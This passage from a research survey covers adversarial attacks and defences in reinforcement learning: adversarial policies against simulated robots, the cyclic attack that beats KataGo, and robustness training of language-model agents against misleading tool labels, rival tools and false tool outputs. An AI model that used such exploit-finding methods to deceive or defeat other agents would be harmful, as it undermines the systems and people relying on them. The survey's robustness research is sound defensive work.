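Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims, which had never seen an opponent lying on the floor, would fail against any unfamiliar opponent. They used one opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and both kinds of sumo. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so the victims there were fragile even without an adversary.

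In another control, Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary was winning through what the victim saw. They fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, then replayed the same contests.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

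Blindfolding the runner makes it do worse against an opponent that really tries to block it, but raises its win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more accurate information, since it could ignore what it didn't need.

Activity inside the victim's network supports the same conclusion. The adversary caused patterns of activity that were very unlikely in normal play, but the random opponent, which almost never won, caused patterns that were only slightly less unusual. So the adversary won because of the particular kind of unusual behaviour it had found.

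Good results against noise or unfamiliar opponents are therefore weak evidence of how a policy will cope with input optimised to defeat it. Suppose a certain way of falling confuses the runner, and a random opponent falls that way once in 100,000 games. A tester who watches 1,000 random games has about a 1% chance of seeing it. An adversary in training that comes across something close to it earns a reward, repeats the behaviour more often, and improves on it.

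Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training it against both opponents worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half.

New adversaries trained against either version of the retrained runner won at least as often as the original adversary had. However, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the extra training seems to have removed at least the easiest ways of confusing it from a distance.

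### How an adversary beat KataGo

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so a stronger policy might have had fewer such weaknesses. Go is a good game for testing this. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, so there is no false or hidden information.

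*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead from the suggested moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

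The adversary used a network and search similar to KataGo's, but it learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the move. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues trained it first against an early version of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and then against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

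Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

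Repeating the attack against the corrected version of KataGo produced a new adversary, which uses the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

The cyclic adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so searching harder isn't a practical defence. Search helps somewhat, but it evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network, so it corrects the mistake only when it goes deep enough to reveal the coming capture.

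Training this adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it otherwise plays Go terribly and loses to amateurs. These players therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should win none. A Go expert on the research team learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

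### Three defences for Go

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from cyclic positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring of stones.

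Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others.

The December 2023 version of KataGo had received more than twice as much training on cyclic positions as the May 2023 version. After further training, a cyclic adversary still won 65% of games against the December version at 4,096 visits. It won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a research summary on FAR.AI's website. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used larger, longer rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

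In another attack, which didn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that somebody has already noticed, so the next defence, iterated adversarial training, automated the search for new ones. Starting from the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, Tseng and colleagues repeated two steps for nine rounds:

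1. Train KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. In this step, 18% of its games are against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest are self-play, which preserves its ordinary skill.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary until it wins most games at a chosen search budget or runs out of computing time.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, because its training data included games from every previous round. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

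Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that was not part of the nine rounds. This is a fairer test, since a real attacker wouldn't follow the defender's training schedule. The adversary started from an early version of the cyclic adversary and learned its own variety of ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. After further training against it, a cyclic adversary won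 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, with no extra training, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

| KataGo version or defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, known positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, known positions | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 18% |
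| December 2023, known positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, known positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, known positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, known positions | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cyclic | 512 | 81% |
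| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and several of them built on earlier ones. The win rate was higher against the December 2023 version than against the May version, probably because the attacker was better, since it's hard to see why more practice with rings would make KataGo worse at them. The transformer was also a weaker player than KataGo at the same number of visits.

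### What adversarial training achieved in Go

Adversarial training worked very well against fixed attacks. Adding cyclic positions to a tiny fraction of KataGo's training games was enough to stop the original adversary, and KataGo still played at an excellent level.

It also made new attacks less effective when KataGo searched deeply. The separate adversary stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days, when it won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly gone from winning at low visits to winning at high visits. The defence looks much weaker when KataGo searches little. At 256 visits, the separate adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

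Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But the last adversary's entire training took only 26% as much computation as the last KataGo's, because KataGo's total includes years of ordinary self-play. The separate adversary took less than 5% as much. An attacker needs to find only one weakness and can use it in every game, since a frozen KataGo isn't updated after a loss.

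Most of the successful attacks used new kinds of ring, which suggests that KataGo learned the particular rings in its training but not the general idea. The differences between the rings are slight to a human player. KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones survives if it encloses two safe empty points, called eyes. Checking the four corners around an eye usually shows whether it is safe, but this rule of thumb fails when the group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network misjudges them by applying what it learned from ordinary groups.

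Adding examples by hand corrects most of these errors but can't cover every case. The ring and its eyes can each be large or small, and several groups may be racing to capture one another, each with a different number of empty points left. Wu says people can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of very many combinations.

Wu describes the underlying problem as unsolved, although KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. The interview is undated, but the interviewer says the original research was done a year or two earlier, so Wu's assessment may be from 2024 or 2025.

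KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, which doesn't mention cyclic attacks. The new networks may handle rings better, but the 2024 results are a reason not to assume so, and nobody appears to have published a test.

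In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match, with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided fights, and the article mentions no cyclic attack. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing good Go, whereas before most of the defences were in place, the expert using the cyclic attack could beat KataGo even after giving it nine.

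Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest replacing self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. The second kind has worked in poker and the board game Stratego. It is not yet known whether such methods would remove the cyclic weakness from a superhuman Go program.

### Forces, and why alternating training can go in circles

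An adversary can also interfere with a policy physically. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, one agent learns a task while a second learns to push it off course. This line of work partly inspired the defence developed by Gleave and colleagues, who describe adversaries that apply a force to a robot or change conditions such as friction.

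Suppose the robot takes action $a_t$ and the adversary adds a force $f_t$ no larger than a limit $F$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, f_t), \quad \lVert f_t \rVert \le F$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's. The two agents take turns to train, as in ATLA.

RARL's adversary applies forces to the robot, and the robot's sensors report the effects accurately. If the adversary pushes the robot to the left, the sensors show it moving left. RARL therefore trains a policy to recover from disturbances, but not to handle false observations. A robot that can withstand a hard shove might still walk into a wall if its position sensor is wrong.

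The designer has to choose the limit $F$ carefully. If $F$ is so large that the adversary can always knock the robot over, the robot has nothing to learn from, as in the mazes where no route leads to the cheese. If $F$ is very small, the robot learns little more than it would without an adversary.

Even with a sensible limit, the alternation may never settle. Suppose a robot chooses how far to lean, $x$, and the adversary chooses how hard to push, $y$, both between −1 and 1. The robot does best when its lean matches the push, so its return is

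$$J(x,y) = -(x-y)^2$$

Standing upright, at $x = 0$, is the safest choice, because no push can make the return lower than −1. Suppose the robot instead starts with a slight lean of 0.1, and the two sides take turns finding their best reply to each other. The adversary pushes at −1. The robot learns to lean to −1, and its return rises to 0. The adversary switches to a push of 1, and the return drops to −4. The robot leans to 1, the adversary switches back, and so on.

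The robot never learns to stand upright, and every policy after its first has a worst-case return of −4. Its training record could still look excellent, because it ends each of its turns with a perfect score against the current adversary.

Training against a mixture of past adversaries and the latest one solves the problem in this example. If half the pushes are −1 and half are 1, the average return for a lean of $x$ is $-(x^2+1)$, which is highest at $x = 0$. Such a mixture may partly explain why each KataGo in the nine rounds could still beat the earlier adversaries. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against only one adversary, and it forgot how to play against its normal opponent.

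Taking smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. If the return is $xy$, and the robot adjusts $x$ to raise it while the adversary adjusts $y$ to lower it, the balance point is (0, 0). When both move at once by a step of $\eta$ times the slope, their distance from that point grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each time, so they spiral outwards until they reach the limits. If they take small steps in turn, they circle the point without getting closer. With neural networks, either side can also get stuck in a poor strategy. Tseng and colleagues think this happened to some of their adversaries during the nine rounds, which made a few versions of KataGo look more robust than they were.

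### Fixed and changing opponents in Pong

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) compares a fixed opponent with one that improves, on a small scale, in Pong. It starts from a standard DQN policy that had trained for 45 million steps against the Atari game's built-in opponent. The policy had perfected a "kill shot", always aimed at the top or bottom of the screen, that this opponent couldn't return. The shot relied on a weakness of that one opponent, much as the CoinRun policies relied on the coin's usual place.

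He and colleagues compared this policy with two kinds of self-play. In the first, Pool, the learner plays against opponents drawn from its five most recent saved versions, with a new version saved every 250,000 steps. In the second, Chainer, the learner plays only its predecessor. Once it wins by an average of 15 points over ten matches, it becomes the new opponent and the next learner starts from its weights. The first opponent is the standard DQN policy.

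| Policy | Average score against the standard DQN policy |
|---|---|
| Pool, 0.5 million steps | 18.2 |
| Pool, 4 million steps | 15.1 |
| Pool, 10 million steps | 20.2 |
| Pool, 25 million steps | 20.4 |
| Chainer, 1st policy | 16.7 |
| Chainer, 4th policy | 19.5 |
| Chainer, 7th policy | 20.0 |

Games go to 21 points, so these are heavy defeats for the standard policy. The Pool results are more informative because Pool never trained against the standard policy, while the first Chainer policy trained only against it. A Pool policy with about a ninetieth of the standard policy's training already beat it easily.

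This mainly shows how narrow the standard policy was. He and colleagues also ran a harder test, similar to the attacks on robots and KataGo. They froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent reached the maximum score of 21 against the standard policy within about a million steps. It did worse against the self-play policies, and even after six million steps it scored lower against the later ones than against the earlier ones.

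The self-play networks also contained better information about the game. He and colleagues used a simple linear formula to predict where the ball would land from each network's internal activity. The formula explained 55% of the variation for Pool and 57% for Chainer, compared with 41% for the standard policy.

He and colleagues call both methods adversarial training, but the opponents were frozen earlier copies of the learner. None of them trained specifically to exploit the current policy, as the opponents in RARL and the nine rounds of Go did. The humanoid runner and KataGo had also trained by self-play, and both had serious weaknesses, so the result in Pong may be partly due to the game's simplicity. An opponent whose paddle moves only up and down has few ways to surprise the policy. The study also gives no scores for the self-play policies against the built-in opponent, so it doesn't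 show whether their broader skill made them worse at the original game.

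## Training on noisy and deceptive variants

A varied set of opponents made the Pong policies harder to exploit, although none of those opponents had trained to exploit them. Variant training does something similar with false signals. The designer decides in advance how the signals may go wrong, and the policy trains on random examples. This is simpler to run than adversarial training because there is no second learner to train.

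### Domain randomization step by step

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2017 applied domain randomization to simulator images so that policies trained in simulation could work with real cameras. By 2018 they were also randomizing the physics, and a 2019 version adjusted the randomization ranges automatically during training.

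The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the kinds of disturbance and a range for each, such as a lie rate between 0 and 0.4.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one variant $c$ at random from the distribution $p(c)$.
3. Let the policy play the episode with the disturbed signals, but score it on the true goal.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise its average return, then go back to step 2.

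The learning algorithm itself, such as PPO or DQN, stays the same. For a method that follows the gradient of the return, a batch of $N$ episodes gives the estimate

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[J(\pi_\theta, c)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $g_i$ is the change in the weights that episode $i$ favours.

Because this is a plain average, rare variants have little influence on the policy, as in the mazes where the cheese was rarely outside its usual corner.

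Step 3 matters because a false score would teach the policy the wrong behaviour, as in the boat race. Truthful scoring is easy in a game with a clear rule for winning. In Fibble, for example, the program would falsify some tiles but still reward the player only for finding the real secret word, though apparently no one has tested this.

Truthful scoring is harder when a program generates the whole task. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training environments in which a language model uses dozens of software tools that depend on one another's databases. If the generator adds a tool without the data it needs, a correct series of calls can fail, and training then penalises the model for making them. LongCat's generator therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on is already there.

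### How widely the variants should range

The range of training variants can change which behaviour is best. In the one-move game, trusting the cue was best when the lie rate was drawn from 0 to 0.4, but playing safe was best when it was drawn from 0 to 1. The range also affects how well the policy learns, which Hamed and colleagues measured on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole. The tasks weren't games, and the disturbances changed the physics without giving the policy false information.

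They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment) at five levels of randomization. At the lowest level, the physics never changed. At the next, Narrow, a body's mass varied between 85% and 115% of normal. The range widened with each level, from Moderate to Broad (70% to 130%) to Extensive (50% to 180%). Damping, motor strength, friction and limb length also varied.

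They then froze the policies and tested them in two sets of 15 environments. The first set stayed within the Narrow ranges. The second used values outside the Narrow ranges but inside the Broad ones, so only the Broad and Extensive policies had trained on the full range of these conditions.

Despite their greater coverage, those policies did not consistently beat the Narrow and Moderate policies in the second set, which suggests that coverage was not all that mattered. On one task, spinning an object with a robot finger, Narrow training worked well even though every test condition lay outside its range. In the first set, Narrow training often improved on training with fixed physics, while wider ranges could reduce the gain. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none had a consistent advantage.

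Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide ranges make the task harder to learn and spread the experience too thinly. The second effect can be large when several properties vary at once. If a program draws each property independently and evenly, the share of Extensive episodes that fall inside the Broad ranges is

$$0.46 \times 0.56 \times 0.55 \times 0.59 \times 0.75 \approx 0.06$$

for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length. An Extensive policy would therefore spend about 94% of its training on conditions more extreme in at least one respect than anything in either test.

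The study reports the best of several training runs for each setting, so a designer who trains only once might get a worse policy. The results don't show whether wide ranges make bad runs more common.

### Misleading tool labels

The closest controlled test of training on deceptive variants concerns tool use, not games. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models and also trained two of their own on disturbed tasks, using a method they call ToolRL-DR. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and reused the code of ToolRL, an earlier project that had trained the same model on clean tasks. They used ToolRL's published model for comparison.

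The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each task, the model makes several attempts, four in this case. Each attempt receives a reward $r$ for its format and for calling the correct tool with the correct inputs. GRPO compares this with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Attempts with a positive $\hat{A}$ become more likely, and those with a negative $\hat{A}$ become less likely.

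ToolRL's training used 4,000 clean tasks. For the first new model, Zhou and colleagues replaced all of them with disturbed tasks, drawn evenly from 16 types. Four types introduced typos or paraphrases, six added rival tools, often with the same name as the correct tool, and six made the labels misleading. The second new model trained on roughly half clean and half disturbed tasks. Zhou and colleagues then tested all the models on the same set of tasks, none of which appeared in the training data.

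| Measure | Starting model | Clean training | Half disturbed | All disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 0.608 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.643 |
| Accuracy on disturbed tasks | 0.390 | 0.404 | 0.461 | 0.463 |
| Gap from untidy text | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| Gap from rival tools | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Gap from misleading labels | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.364 | 0.331 |
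| Gap from runtime errors | 0.237 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Training entirely on disturbed tasks raised accuracy on such tasks from 0.404 to 0.463. Most of the gain came from misleading labels, where the gap fell from 0.450 to 0.331, and from runtime errors, which were not in the training data. The gap from rival tools barely changed, although six of the 16 training types were rival tools. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, at 0.638 and 0.643, a difference far smaller than the margin of error of 0.065.

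Training on half the disturbed data worked almost as well as training on all of it. Zhou and colleagues describe a dose response, in which more disturbed training data leads to smaller gaps for misleading labels and untidy text. The results for labels fit this pattern, but for untidy text, the model trained on half the disturbed data had the largest gap of the three trained models. The differences for untidy text are small enough to be due to chance.

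In the one-move game, a policy that learned to play safe gave up 9 of the 10 points available when the cue was true. The tool-using model could usually avoid this tradeoff by checking a tool's name against its description. In some tasks, the user asks for a cheap option, and a rival tool has "Budget" in its name but a higher price in its description. A policy that learns to read the description does well whether or not the name is accurate.

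The detailed results suggest that the model learned to rely less on names. Zhou and colleagues also ran versions of the test in which the rival tool's name ended in a neutral "1". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Request | Name of the rival tool | Clean training | All disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap option | Suggests a low price | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Cheap option | Neutral | 39.2% | 45.1% |
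| Fast option | Suggests speed | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| Fast option | Neutral | 31.4% | 46.1% |

After clean training, a tempting name halved accuracy on the cheap-option tasks. After training on disturbed tasks, the name made almost no difference on the cheap-option tasks, though it may still have had some effect on requests for speed. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

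Accuracy stayed low on two other versions, in which the correct tool had an abbreviated name. It was 6% and 7% after clean training, and 14% and 12% after disturbed training. In one task, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the tools include "country_info.capital" and "cou_info.cap", but only the second counts as correct. A person might choose the unabbreviated tool too, so the low scores may partly reflect how the test defines a correct answer.

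The comparison uses only one small model and one training run per condition. The margins of error account for the limited number of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. Larger models trained on clean data don't seem to avoid the problem, though. LoopTool-32B, which has about ten times as many parameters, had the study's highest clean accuracy, 0.779, but its gap under misleading labels was 0.509.

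### Disturbances left out of training

Designers can't foresee every way a signal might mislead a policy, so it matters whether training on one kind of disturbance helps with another. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained two more models on equally large sets, each made from 1,881 distinct disturbed tasks. One set contained untidy text, rival tools and misleading labels, and the other left out the misleading labels.

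| Training data | Accuracy with misleading labels |
|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 18.8% |
| Untidy text and rival tools | 23.0% |
| Untidy text, rival tools and misleading labels | 30.3% |

Training on the other disturbances raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.8. Adding misleading labels raised it by another 7.3 points. A little over a third of the total gain therefore came without training on misleading labels.

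This transfer is easier to explain than general resistance to deception would be. Many of the rival tools had the same name as the correct tool, so the model could tell them apart only by their descriptions or inputs. Checking these also helps when names are misleading. A policy trained on typos alone might gain much less, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of typos from that of rival tools.

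### Did the model learn to retry?

More surprisingly, training on disturbed tasks narrowed the gap for runtime errors, even though neither the clean nor the disturbed training data contained them. In these tests, the model's first tool call returns an error message, such as a timeout, and the model gets another turn. It scores a point if it then calls the right tool correctly. The gap was 0.315 after clean training and 0.231 after training on disturbed tasks.

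Zhou and colleagues attribute this to more persistent retrying. Across 1,194 tests, the model trained on clean tasks failed 808 times, 380 with no second call and 428 with a wrong one. The model trained on disturbed tasks failed 702 times, about 240 with no second call and 462 with a wrong one. It therefore gave up about 140 fewer times but made 34 more wrong calls, for a net gain of 106 correct answers.

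These figures fit the explanation, but the result looks less like a newly learned skill when compared with the starting model. Before either kind of training, the model's gap was 0.237, almost the same as after training on disturbed tasks. Its success rate on the error tests was 37.1%, which fell to 32.3% after clean training and rose to 41.2% after training on disturbed tasks. That rise of about 4 points is similar to the 3.5-point rise in clean accuracy. Much of the apparent transfer therefore seems to come from avoiding a loss that clean training causes.

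This interpretation is supported by another model in the study, which was trained from the same 3B model to imitate correct tool calls in clean tasks. Its accuracy on clean tasks was 59.8%, but it recovered from errors only about 2% of the time. Training only on episodes in which every tool works may weaken a model's ability to recover, and imitation seems to weaken it much more than reinforcement learning does.

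The effect also varied with the type of error. After a "too many requests" error, the clean-trained model succeeded 7% of the time, while the model trained on disturbed tasks succeeded 19% of the time, the same as the starting model. After a server error, the model trained on disturbed tasks succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 40% for the starting model, so the training may have helped there. But the margins of error on these percentages range from 3.5 to 7 points.

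The scoring may overstate how useful persistence is in practice. A model gets full credit for immediately repeating its call, even after a message that its credentials are invalid. In a real system, the second call would probably fail too, and asking the user for new credentials might be better.

Repeating the error is a better test of persistence. When Zhou and colleagues made a timeout recur up to three times, the success rate of the model trained on clean tasks fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They don't report this test for the model trained on disturbed tasks, so it is unclear whether that model would keep trying.

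### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

In ToolRL-DR's training, a wrong tool call ended the task. In a longer task, a false answer from a tool can cause the model to make several more mistakes before it receives any reward. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NoisyAgent, a training method for such longer tasks.

NoisyAgent disturbs both the simulated user's messages to the model and the results the model gets from tools. The user may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. A tool may fail, return incomplete or false information, or surround the answer with unnecessary text. Another language model writes the disturbances. They leave the task's goal unchanged, and Chen and colleagues designed them to keep the task solvable.

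The method builds on GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that also compares a group of attempts at the same task. Here the model makes 64 attempts at each task, and at most half of them are noisy. The main change is that NoisyAgent calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for the clean attempts and the noisy ones:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \hat{A}^{\text{noisy}} = \frac{r-\mu_{\text{noisy}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

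Suppose the model succeeds in three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all eight attempts share one average, every success gets +1 and every failure gets −1. The clean attempts then score higher as a group only because they were easier.

With separate averages, a clean success gets about +0.58 and a noisy success +1.73. A clean failure gets −1.73 and a noisy failure −0.58. The update therefore rewards success more under difficult conditions and penalizes failure more under easy ones.

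The noise also becomes harder over time. Training starts with clean attempts, and the program then measures the gap between the clean and noisy success rates for each type of noise. Once the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes that type more severe and adds it to more attempts. As with other robustness gaps, this one is also small when the model fails nearly every clean attempt, so the program could in principle increase the noise in tasks that the model hasn't yet learned to do.

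### How NoisyAgent performed

Chen and colleagues trained the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them on customer-service and shopping tasks. The table compares Qwen3-32B after plain GSPO training and after NoisyAgent training. Each cell gives the average success rate in clean tests, then the rate in noisy tests.

| Area | GSPO | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.6% / 37.7% | 60.3% / 43.2% |
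| Airline | 46.5% / 39.0% | 49.5% / 46.0% |
| Telecom | 43.9% / 39.3% | 45.4% / 43.4% |
| Delivery | 27.3% / 23.8% | 29.0% / 28.8% |
| In-store services | 30.5% / 17.5% | 32.3% / 22.0% |
| Travel | 9.0% / 7.5% | 9.8% / 9.5% |

NoisyAgent did better in every row. Its average gain in the noisy tests was 4.7 percentage points for the larger model and 3.8 for the smaller one. In the clean tests, the gains averaged 1.8 and 1.3 points.

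The gains in clean environments are harder to interpret because each is small. The smaller model gained one point in Delivery, or four more successes in 400 attempts. But performance improved in all 12 clean comparisons, so training with noise at least doesn't seem to have harmed clean performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the noise adds difficulty and teaches the model to recover from errors.

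NoisyAgent training also changed how the smaller model worked, but not in the way the proposed retry habit would. In noisy retail tasks, the model averaged 11.4 tool calls after this training, compared with 13.7 after plain GSPO. Its replies were about twice as long, even in clean tasks, so the improved model may cost more to run.

The test noise resembled the training noise. It came from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that several of the same researchers developed. The benchmark includes all of NoisyAgent's noise types and adds two more, in which the user changes the subject or probes the limits of the model's knowledge. The results therefore provide little evidence about kinds of deception missing from training. They also combine all the noise types in one score, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from handling false tool outputs.

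A language model writes AgentNoiseBench's noise, following instructions that Wang and colleagues tuned to lower the score of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for every other model. On one set of tasks, tool noise lowered o3's success rate from 70% to 57%, GPT-5.2's from 81% to 61%, and GPT-4.1's from 56% to 30%. Noise tuned against o3 thus lowered the success rates of some other models even more. But the noise didn't adapt to NoisyAgent, which could have weaknesses that a dedicated adversary would find.

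### Why noise on every attempt failed

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using the smaller model in the Delivery area.

| Training | Clean success rate | Noisy success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Fixed noise level | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| No noise (plain GSPO) | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise on every attempt | 14.8% | 13.3% |
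| Starting model, no training | 13.8% | 11.8% |

Putting noise on every attempt removed nearly all the benefit of training, even in the noisy test. Raising the difficulty gradually added only 1.5 points in the noisy test and under one point in the clean test, so keeping some clean attempts seems far more important.

This comparison probably changes more than the share of clean attempts, though. Without clean attempts, the program can't calculate the gap that controls the schedule, and there is only one group to normalise. No separate test shows how much the two averages contribute.

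The failure appears to conflict with ToolRL-DR, in which training entirely on disturbed tasks worked well. The length of the tasks may explain the difference. A ToolRL-DR task could be scored after a single turn, whereas the starting model for NoisyAgent made about 14 tool calls in a noisy retail task. If each call had a 10% chance of a mistake that ruined the attempt, a one-call task would still succeed 90% of the time, but a 14-call task would succeed only

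$$0.9^{14} \approx 23\%$$

of the time. When nearly all the attempts at a task fail, their rewards are nearly all the same, and the model has little to learn from. Clean attempts supply more successes, so the model can learn the task itself while it learns to cope with noise.

The kinds of disturbance also differ. A quarter of the disturbance types in ToolRL-DR changed only spelling or wording, which hardly affected accuracy even without special training, so "all disturbed" is a much milder condition there than in NoisyAgent.

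### Games with generated levels

Game designers can vary training by generating new levels instead of disturbing the signals. Samvelyan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes several tools for this, including MiniHack, which creates tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. The designer writes a short description of a level and leaves some parts to chance. For example, the description might include two rivers of lava, water or ice, two random monsters, and trees in place of 5% of the floor. Every episode can then have a different map with the same goal.

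In a two-player game, the opponent can vary too, and some weaknesses appear only against a particular opponent on a particular level. Suppose the policy's regret, the difference between the best possible return and its own, is 0.5 on an open level against either of two opponents. On a level full of walls, it is 0.1 against the first opponent and 0.8 against the second. A program that chose the level separately from the opponent would pick the open level, because its average regret is higher (0.5 versus 0.45), and miss the worst combination.

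Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, searches for such combinations. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of levels on which the policy has shown high regret. It then trains the policy on pairs of opponents and levels from these stores. MAESTRO combines variant and adversarial training, because it starts with random variants but selects those that expose the policy's weaknesses.

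In LaserTag, a shooting game on a grid, MAESTRO selected levels with more walls as training went on. In a racing game, it selected tracks with more sharp turns. Samvelyan then tested the policies on levels not used in training, including LaserTag maps designed by people and tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

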